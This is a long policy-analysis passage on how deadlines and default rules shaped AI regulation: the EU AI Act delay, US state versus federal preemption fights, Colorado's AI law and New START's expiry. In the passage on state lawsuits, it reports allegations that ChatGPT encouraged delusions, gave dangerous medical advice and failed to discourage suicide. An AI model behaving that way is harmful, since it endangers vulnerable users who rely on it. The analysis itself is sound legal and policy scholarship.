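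The deal still needed work. The negotiators' working document, the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), sets the three institutions' positions beside the agreed wording. On the evening of 8 May it contained notes for the Commission to suggest drafting and for Parliament to check a clause. On 13 May the Council promised in writing to approve Parliament's position if Parliament adopted the agreed text. Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council on 29 June, and the presidents signed on 8 July.

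The EU published the regulation in its Official Journal on 24 July. An EU regulation normally enters into force 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August, after the old rules had begun to apply. The lawmakers shortened the wait to three days.

The table compares what each institution asked for with the default and with the text in the Official Journal.

| Issue | Commission | Parliament | Council | Default | Final text |
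|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Six months after a Commission decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of duties for high-risk AI in products | 12 months after a Commission decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
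| Products with their own safety law | No change to the list | Move all 12 groups to Section B | No change to the list, but guidelines | All 12 groups stay in Section A | Machinery moves; the Commission may remove overlaps for the rest |
| "Nudifier" apps | No ban | Ban | Ban from 2 February 2027 | No ban in the Act | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Marking AI-made content, for systems already on the market | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
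| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments encourage firms to improve it | Firms must support it | Governments encourage firms to improve it | Firms must ensure a sufficient level | Firms must support it, with no set level |
| Public registration of systems whose providers have decided they are not high-risk | Abolish | Keep, with a shorter form | Keep, with a shorter form | Full form | Keep, with a shorter form |

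Under the European Union's final regulation, the ban on nudifiers has applied since 2 December 2026. The Council's mandate had proposed 2 February 2027. The ban covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a system built to make such material, or one that foreseeably makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The Council had asked for "effective" safeguards, a stricter standard.

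### Who gained from the August deadline

In the agenda-setter model, whoever writes the proposal gets more when the default is worse for those voting on it. The Commission wrote the proposal, and the default, the August deadline, was bad for everyone, so a simple reading of the model implies that the Commission would get nearly all it wanted.

The Commission could not make Parliament and the Council a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because they can amend its proposals. It can withdraw a proposal, and the Council needs unanimity to amend one over its objection, but a Commission that badly wanted the delay could hardly threaten to withdraw its proposal. Whenever Parliament and the Council agreed with each other against the Commission, they won. They removed the conditional start date, kept the public register, and allowed companies to process sensitive personal data to correct bias only where "strictly"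 necessary, when the Commission had proposed "necessary". The Commission did set the two final dates, since nobody proposed different ones.

The model fits the vote of 16 June better. By then the negotiators had a finished text, and the Council had promised to accept only that text. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the promise among the grounds for the vote. A member who disliked the changes for machinery could propose an amendment, but adopting it would have reopened the deal 47 days before the August deadline. In practice, members had to choose between accepting the whole package and keeping that deadline. The few people who had negotiated the text in May held the agenda setter's power.

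In the negotiations, the default seems to have helped whichever institution's position was closer to it. The Council wanted to keep the existing product list, and 11 of its 12 groups stayed. Parliament wanted to soften the existing duty on staff knowledge of AI, while the Council wanted to remove it from firms altogether. The final wording is nearly the same as Parliament's.

The negotiation over marking AI-made content allows a rough calculation because the positions are dates. From August 2026 the Act requires providers to mark the output of generative systems so that software can recognise it as artificial. Parliament wanted to give existing systems three extra months and the Council wanted six. Without an agreement, existing systems would get no extra time. If each institution dislikes every month of distance from its own position equally, an extension of x months, between three and six,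 gains Parliament 6 − x and the Council x compared with no extension. Under Nash's formula, the extension is the x in that range that maximises x × (6 − x), which is three, Parliament's position. The Council concedes in this calculation because it would lose more if the talks failed. The actual extension was four months, one month longer than the formula gives but still closer to Parliament's position than to the Council's.

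None of this is strong proof. All the points were negotiated as one package, so an institution may have traded one for another, and negotiators often start from positions they don't expect to keep. The start dates also don't fit the pattern, since the fixed dates are at least as far from the default as any the Commission's mechanism would have produced. On that point, however, no institution with a veto wanted an earlier date.

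### Were the standards simply late?

A simpler explanation for the delay, which needs no bargaining theory, is that the technical standards were late. The Act states its high-risk requirements in broad terms, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but the committees missed that date by a wide margin. On this account, any sensible legislature would have delayed the requirements, whatever the default was.

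The preamble to the amending regulation gives this reason, which has merit. Some manufacturers may certify their own products only if they have followed harmonised standards, or official substitutes, that cover all the Act's high-risk requirements. Without these, they need an outside inspection body, and EU countries were late in approving those too. The final text eases the shortage by letting inspection bodies already approved for product safety assess AI as well, provided they apply for approval under the Act by 28 January 2028.

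But this bottleneck was most severe for the systems with the latest deadline. Under the original Act, providers of most stand-alone systems check their own compliance without an outside inspector, whether or not standards exist. The main exception is biometric systems such as facial recognition. For a company selling software that ranks job applicants, late standards meant more legal uncertainty and higher costs, but did not make compliance impossible.

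The lawmakers' choices also suggest that late standards were only part of the reason for the changes. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to the supporting material being ready, which would have been the better design if standards were the only concern, but the lawmakers removed that mechanism. The duties will now start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, although the preamble urges the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time. Several of the changes, such as the softer duty on staff knowledge and the new treatment of machinery, have little to do with standards.

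The timing is even harder to explain by the late standards, which were as late on 28 April, when the talks failed, as on 7 May, when the talks succeeded. The approaching deadline could explain the difference, but so could nine more days of drafting. Most likely, the late standards made everyone want a delay, and the date in the law made them settle everything else in time to get it.

Raposo instead attributes the problem to overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. If Raposo is right, finishing the standards will not solve it, and companies will ask for another delay in 2027.

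The delay will also have effects after it ends, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them until its maker significantly changes its design. Under the preamble, a company that has sold a single unit of a model before that date can go on selling identical units afterwards. The 16-month delay for stand-alone systems therefore gives companies longer to bring out systems that will stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

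### Fallbacks written into the Act

The original Act includes defaults for some cases in which other people's work arrives late.

Article 41 contains the fallback for late standards. If the standards bodies refuse the Commission's request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time, the Commission may write "common specifications". Following them gives a company the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. A company that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least as good. When a suitable standard appears, the Commission must repeal the specifications that the standard replaces.

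Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications but does not require it to. By 2026 the conditions for using it were arguably met, yet lawmakers listed common specifications among the things that were late. Writing them would have required largely the same engineers who were already struggling in the standards committees. A fallback that depends on someone doing the missing work is much weaker than one that takes effect automatically.

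The Act has a similar arrangement for general-purpose models. Its duties for them are also broad, and it provides for a code of practice on how to meet them. Under Article 56, the code had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If it was unfinished by 2 August 2025, or if the EU's AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules instead. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the code with comments from around a thousand participants. They published it on 10 July, ten weeks late but three weeks before the August deadline. The Commission judged it adequate on 1 August, the day before the duties began.

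The 2026 amendment added fallbacks of the opposite kind, which take effect when nobody acts. When the Commission uses its new power to switch off overlapping requirements for products, its decision becomes law unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. In ordinary EU lawmaking, the old rule stays in place unless Parliament and the Council agree to change it.

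The effect of a delay by the Commission depends on the product. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which requirements overlap for products such as lifts and medical devices. If it misses that date, their makers must meet all the requirements of both the Act and the law specific to their product. For machinery, the Commission has to write the Act's requirements into the machinery regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. If it fails to do so, machine makers will have to meet only the existing machinery regulation, which has some rules for self-learning machines but not the Act's full set of requirements. Lobbyists for medical device makers therefore have a strong reason to press the Commission to act on time, while those for machine makers may not mind a delay.

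### Penalty defaults

Lawmakers may have reason to choose a default that nobody likes, as the lawyers Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner showed for contracts in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). Courts often have to fill in a term that the parties left out, and the usual advice was to supply whatever most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner argued that it is sometimes better to supply a term that at least one party dislikes, because that party will then raise the issue before the contract is made. They called this a penalty default.

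The simplest example comes from American sales law. If a contract leaves out the price, the court fills in a reasonable one, but if it leaves out the quantity, the court generally refuses to enforce it. Hardly anyone signs a contract to buy nothing, but the parties can write down a quantity far more easily than a court can guess it later. The better-known example is an English case of 1854, in which a mill stood idle because a carrier delivered its broken crankshaft late. The court refused to compensate the miller for lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. This gives customers with an unusually large amount at stake a reason to say so when hiring a carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

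Legal scholars disagree about how common penalty default rules are. Eric Posner argued in 2006 that contract law contains none, and that the supposed examples have more ordinary explanations. For AI, what courts intended matters less than whether an unpleasant default makes well-informed parties reveal what they know.

The fallback for the code of practice was that the Commission could write rules without the AI companies. This gave the companies a reason to take part and explain what was feasible, which was useful because they know much more about their models than the Commission does. But the penalty was mild. The Commission did not have to write any rules, and a company willing to follow the code might even have preferred them, because they would have bound its competitors as well.

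The high-risk deadline of August 2026 also worked like a penalty default, whether or not anyone intended it to. Strict duties without standards were unpleasant for companies, many of which have engineers on the standards committees, so the deadline should have encouraged them to finish the standards. It wasn't enough, because no company could complete a standard alone and it was easier for them to join in asking lawmakers to postpone the deadline. The threat of zero funding for American agencies was also weak because few people believed that Congress would carry it out. A penalty default needs to fall on people who can do what it is meant to make them do and who believe that it will apply.

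### Who signed the code

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

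A company that refuses to sign must still follow the law. Every provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give information to firms that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

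A company that signs the code can use it to show compliance, while one that doesn't has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" to the Commission, which told companies that it would probably ask non-signatories for more information. This requirement looks more like Ayres and Gertner's idea than the fallback on common rules does, because a company that doesn't sign has to explain what it does instead. It also applies automatically to each company that refuses, without the Commission having to draft anything.

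Signing a code brings only a modest legal advantage. According to the preamble of the 2026 amendment, the codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The amendment also removed the Commission's power under the original Act to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have extended it to firms that never signed, such as Meta. The Commission can still impose common rules if the code proves inadequate. As long as the Commission is satisfied with the code, a company that stays out has less to fear than it did in 2025.

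### The withdrawn liability directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over harm from AI under the ordinary rules on fault. The proposal failed, and no scheduled rule was set to take effect in its place. People who sue under the ordinary rules must prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult when the cause lies inside a complicated model. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output unless the company disproved it.

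Parliament and the Council never came close to agreeing on the proposed AI Liability Directive. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Governments had no deadline for reaching a deal. National law continued to apply, so a government satisfied with its own courts' rules could wait indefinitely.

With the proposed AI Liability Directive withdrawn, claims over harm caused by AI fall under each country's ordinary fault law and the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Fault law leaves claimants with the burden of proof that the proposal was meant to ease. The Product Liability Directive was adopted in 2024 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not anyone was careless, and it counts software, including AI,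 as a product. It also contains some of what the withdrawn proposal would have offered. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

The new directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use for work. It does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program should therefore find it easier to sue than before, but a job applicant rejected by a biased program still has to rely on national law and the EU's existing rules against discrimination.

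## State law when the US Congress does not act

When Congress does not act, state law mostly governs AI in the United States. The Constitution leaves states free to legislate on most subjects, including product safety and consumer protection, unless a valid federal law overrides them. A bill that fails in Congress does not override state law, so existing state AI laws stay in force and states can keep passing new ones.

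Most AI bills in Congress have stalled. House committees approved 11 in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Senate was considering a ban on superintelligence, a "kill switch" bill and a safety bill, but had not scheduled a vote on any of them, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

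### Floors and ceilings

Federal law can preempt state law in two ways. Floor preemption sets a national minimum and lets states be stricter, as many are when they require employers to pay more than the federal minimum wage. Ceiling preemption stops states from going beyond the federal rule. If Congress gave AI companies 15 days to report a serious incident, a state's 72-hour deadline would stand under floor preemption but not under ceiling preemption. Congress can also impose a ceiling without setting a federal standard. In 1978 it barred states from regulating air fares while winding down federal control of them.

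Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10, and the states' rules stand at 4. One group of legislators sides with the companies and wants laxer rules, and another wants stricter ones. A federal law needs votes from both. If strictness were the only issue, no ceiling could pass, because any change from 4 would be worse for one group. But companies also prefer one rule to several. If they value that as much as two points of strictness, their allies will accept a federal ceiling of up to 6. The other group will accept anything above 4, so the two groups can bargain over a ceiling between 4 and 6.

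If the states then tighten their rules to 6, the range becomes 6 to 8. Each new state law means companies must accept a stricter rule in exchange for a ceiling. If the new law also makes the states' rules differ more from one another, companies gain more from a single rule, so the range widens.

The group that wants strict rules also has to consider laws that states have not yet passed. If it expects state laws to reach a strictness of 7 within a few years, it may refuse a permanent ceiling of 6, even though 6 is stricter than any law in force. A sunset clause that ends the ceiling after a few years makes refusal less likely.

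A federal floor would leave every stricter state law in place, so the group that wants strict rules would lose nothing. But companies would gain almost nothing, so their allies have little reason to vote for it.

### Attempts to clear away state law

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without setting general federal rules in their place. Republican leaders used a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, instead of the usual 60 votes. Senators tied the moratorium to broadband money, and Republicans Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with exceptions. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

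That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz also voted to strike the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed. But the moratorium could not win even a simple majority, so the 60-vote rule was not what saved the state laws.

Late in 2025, House leaders tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Members who would reject preemption by itself might accept it to keep the defence bill from failing. The tactic works only if the leaders are willing to let the defence bill fail, and in early December they dropped preemption from it.

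The White House was preparing to act alone while the defence bill was still under negotiation. A draft executive order leaked on 19 November (Broadband Breakfast, 2025), and President Trump signed the final version on 11 December as Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order was what Muthoo calls an outside option, something the administration could do if it gave up on Congress. It was a fairly weak one, because a president cannot repeal a state law by order.

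Instead, the order directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose their "non-deployment" broadband funds, a share of a $42.45 billion federal programme.
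- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had 90 days to explain when its own statute overrides state laws that make AI models change "truthful outputs".

The order also called for a proposal to Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

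Much of this depended on the Commerce Department's list, which was due on 11 March 2026. Without it, no state was formally "onerous", and the FCC's 90-day clock could not start. In early March the agency that manages the broadband money postponed its guidance on how states could spend $21 billion and which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On 11 June, members of Congress complained in a letter released by Rep. April McClain Delaney's office (2026) that states still lacked basic guidance.

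The task force also moved slowly. Baker Botts explains in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* that state law changes only if the Commerce Department refers a law, the Justice Department sues and a court grants an injunction. The order is a little more flexible, since it lets the task force challenge laws the Commerce Department has not referred. Either way, companies must follow the state law until a court blocks it.

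In March 2026 the White House published its National AI Legislative Framework, asking Congress to override state laws on AI development. The framework had no legal force. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected that it protected companies instead of people.

The FTC's statement came on 1 July, nearly four months after its deadline. The commission proposed to treat a company as deceptive if it steers an AI system's answers away from what consumers reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. The FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI Act as a law that seems to force companies to alter their models' output, and argued that federal law impliedly preempts such laws to the extent that they conflict with it.

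The argument for preemption has a weak point, because the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that, under some conditions, a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by describing its model's aims truthfully. If a company can obey Colorado and satisfy the FTC by telling its users what it is doing, the two laws hardly conflict. EPIC (2026) argued that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws at all. The statement is also guidance, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out. It tells companies how the commission reads the law, but only a court could hold that a state law is invalid.

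### What the states enacted meanwhile

While the federal government was trying to remove state laws, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
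| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Similar transparency duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's SB 53 changed the default least. Leading companies had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, so they would not have given up much to get rid of the law. But it gave people who wanted strict rules something to lose. Before it was signed in September 2025, even a federal law with weak duties on frontier developers would have been an improvement for them. Afterwards, they could compare federal proposals with California's law and reject any that were weaker.

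New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the executive order, evidently undeterred by the threat to broadband funds. The act's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents meant large developers would soon face different rules in different states, which made a single national rule more valuable to them. It also gave their opponents a stricter rule to demand in return for accepting a national one. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation.

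Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, so companies that oppose them have until then to get Congress to override the requirement. Legislators who favour audits can wait for that date and reject any federal limit on state AI rules that does not include them.

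### From a three-year freeze to a floor

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The Illinois legislature had just passed SB 315, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* suggests the timing was probably no coincidence. The draft would have required frontier developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents, and it also covered whistleblower protections and independent verification bodies. In return, it would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

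Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft Great American AI Act offered an exchange in which companies would get a single rule and people who wanted regulation would get federal duties that applied nationwide. States would regain their powers after three years unless Congress renewed the ban, which should have made it easier to accept. But House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it preempted so many state laws.

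Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an independent audit every year. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether their safeguards were adequate. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could restrict or suspend it for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for renewable 90-day periods after a full one. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day for breaching the publication and audit duties, and $10 million for disobeying an order from the Secretary.

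In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. Generally applicable laws and laws protecting children would remain in force. A court might read "new" as sparing existing laws, but Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause was aimed at.

The narrower clause won over some opponents. Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now backed the bill. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, still objected to the remaining preemption and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September, according to LegiScan's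 *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

By then, many advocates no longer wanted to give up state rules to get federal ones. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for strong federal minimum standards that let states go further. They wrote that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

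The AI company Anthropic had its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger rules later. Bargaining theory supports that worry. A weak federal law becomes the default once it passes, and strengthening it requires another act of Congress. If the law falls within the gridlock interval, it could last for many years.

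In November, Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in place. By early December there were three main federal proposals, and none of them would preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

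- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

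The proposals changed in the way the worked example implies. In 2025 the companies' allies asked for a ceiling and offered almost nothing in return. In June 2026 they offered federal duties, in July they offered stricter duties and asked for less preemption, and by December the main bills contained no ceiling. But state laws were only one of the pressures on Congress. Bullock traces a change of mood in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Several incidents involving AI agents followed that summer. In November the Democrats won control of Congress starting in January, which gave them less reason to accept a poor deal before they could write the bills themselves.

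Dropping the ceiling has also reduced support. Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan has said they are still talking, and the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. A floor also has to get past a president whose stated policy is a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

A White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so companies may face some auditing whatever Congress does.

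The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. The RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Colorado's scheduled law

Colorado is a second test of how a scheduled rule affects negotiations. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required companies that built or used such software to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used it also had to assess its effects and notify the people concerned. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked lawmakers to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

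Colorado's lawmakers tried twice in 2025 to amend the state's AI law. A bill failed in the spring, and in an August special session a tentative deal collapsed over how to divide liability between companies that build AI and companies that use it. Five months before the law was due to take effect, lawmakers moved the start date to 30 June 2026. As in Brussels the following year, the key parties all preferred a later date. Unlike in Brussels, Colorado's lawmakers passed the delay without other changes, which also removed the pressure to settle the dispute over liability.

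On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to strike down Colorado's AI discrimination law. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making developers discriminate by race, sex and religion. The case also raised AI developers' free-speech rights, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) explains. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, but made no such promise to other companies. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado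 AI Law* (2026) advised employers to prepare as though the law would take effect on 30 June.

On 14 May, about six weeks before that date, Polis signed a weaker replacement. The new law dropped the general duty to prevent discrimination and relied mainly on telling people when software influences an important decision about them. It also delayed the start to January 2027.

A lawsuit can weaken a scheduled rule before any judge rules on it. Suppose the original law rates 8 on the strictness scale, and both sides think a court is equally likely to uphold it or to strike it down and leave nothing in its place. The expected default is then 4. If both sides dislike risk, they have reason to settle near 4, although neither would have accepted such a deal when the law seemed certain to take effect.

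The lawsuit probably doesn't explain most of the change, though. Polis had wanted a revision for two years, and supporters of reform were about to introduce a bill when the Justice Department joined the case, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Replacing the law took only ordinary majorities and the signature of a governor who had never liked it. The EU had a similar deadline, but those who could block changes there mostly agreed on keeping the high-risk duties, so companies got extra time and only modest substantive changes.

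The federal campaign against Colorado also continued after the concession. The FTC's July statement used the "recently revised" act as its example of a law that might lead companies to deceive consumers.

### Suing under ordinary law

Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which its attorney general can enforce against any kind of business, so AI companies are covered even in states with no AI statute. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The company also faces more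 than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

The FTC has the same kind of power at the federal level. In October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Without any new act of Congress, the commission was investigating AI companies under the same ban on deceptive practices that it had used in July to argue against state AI laws.

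It is too early to know from these cases whether existing law can govern AI when legislators fail. An attorney general has to show that a company misled or unfairly harmed consumers. This standard suits a chatbot marketed to teenagers much better than a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, because there may be no consumers to mislead. Ordinary law also does not require companies to report accidents to the government the way SB 53 does. However, a settlement can impose duties much like regulation. FTC settlements, for example, often require outside assessments and commonly last 20 years.

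These suits make a federal ceiling on state AI rules less useful to companies. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have preserved generally applicable laws, so the attorneys general could have continued their suits even if it had passed. A company more worried about jury verdicts than audits would instead need a law that limits its liability.

### The argument over a patchwork

The usual argument for preemption is that state laws create a patchwork. The executive order describes 50 different regulatory regimes that are especially hard on start-ups. That is a fair objection to laws like Colorado's original act, which applied to many ordinary businesses that use AI, but it is a weaker objection to the laws on frontier developers. New York's framework and reporting duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California uses the same threshold. Firms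 that large can afford to comply with both states' laws, though the differences still add some cost.

Companies can also often satisfy several states by meeting the strictest standard. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. This does not work if one state requires what another forbids. The FTC says Colorado's law conflicts in this way with the law the FTC enforces, but the main duties in the three frontier laws do not conflict in this way.

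Another complaint is that the strictest large state ends up governing everyone. A congressional letter published by Rep. Gabe Evans's office objects that the RAISE Act would make New York a de facto national regulator, because it covers models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part in New York state". Texans did not elect New York's legislature, so the complaint has some merit on democratic grounds. It is weaker as a legal argument, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state, although most of the farms it affected were elsewhere. Congress can also override New York's rule by passing its own.

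Obernolte and Trahan argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government) that the risks of AI don't stop at state lines. That is true, and a good reason to have a federal law, but a federal minimum that states could add to would address that problem just as well as a law that barred additional state rules. The case for barring them has to be that they do harm, or that companies and their allies will not accept federal rules otherwise.

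Defenders of state law reply that the states acted while Congress did not, and that a federal ceiling would replace laws in force with a promise of federal enforcement. Their argument was strongest against the 2025 moratorium, which offered no general federal rules. It was weaker against the July FRONTIER Act, which would have let the federal government suspend a dangerous model. The main duties in the three state laws do not include that power, so someone who cared only about catastrophic risk could reasonably have accepted a ceiling in exchange for it.

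They also describe the states as laboratories that try out different rules so that others can copy the best. This is less persuasive than usual for frontier AI, because the same few companies must obey all three laws at once, so nobody can compare companies under New York's rules with similar ones under California's. The states can still test whether a duty is workable at all. Illinois, for example, may have some experience of running mandatory audits by the time Congress next debates them.

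## Arms control limits that expire or never take effect

State law takes over when Congress fails to act on AI, but countries often have no other law to fall back on when an arms control treaty expires or never enters into force. Each government then does what it thinks is in its interest. Governments have sometimes still followed limits for years when they were not legally bound by them. Their reasons for doing so matter for AI because governments could easily sign a treaty on advanced AI and then fail to ratify it or let it lapse.

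### New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 strategic warheads deployed on long-range missiles and bombers, and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year and check how many warheads a missile carried. The two countries met the limits by 2018, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026).

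Inspections under the New START treaty stopped during the pandemic in 2020, long before the treaty ended, and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. It seems to have roughly done so, though the US State Department thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024.

DiNanno (2026), the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that New START allowed a single five-year extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, offered to keep the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply, leaving no legally binding limit on the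 strategic weapons either country deploys. On paper, both countries still had a vague duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

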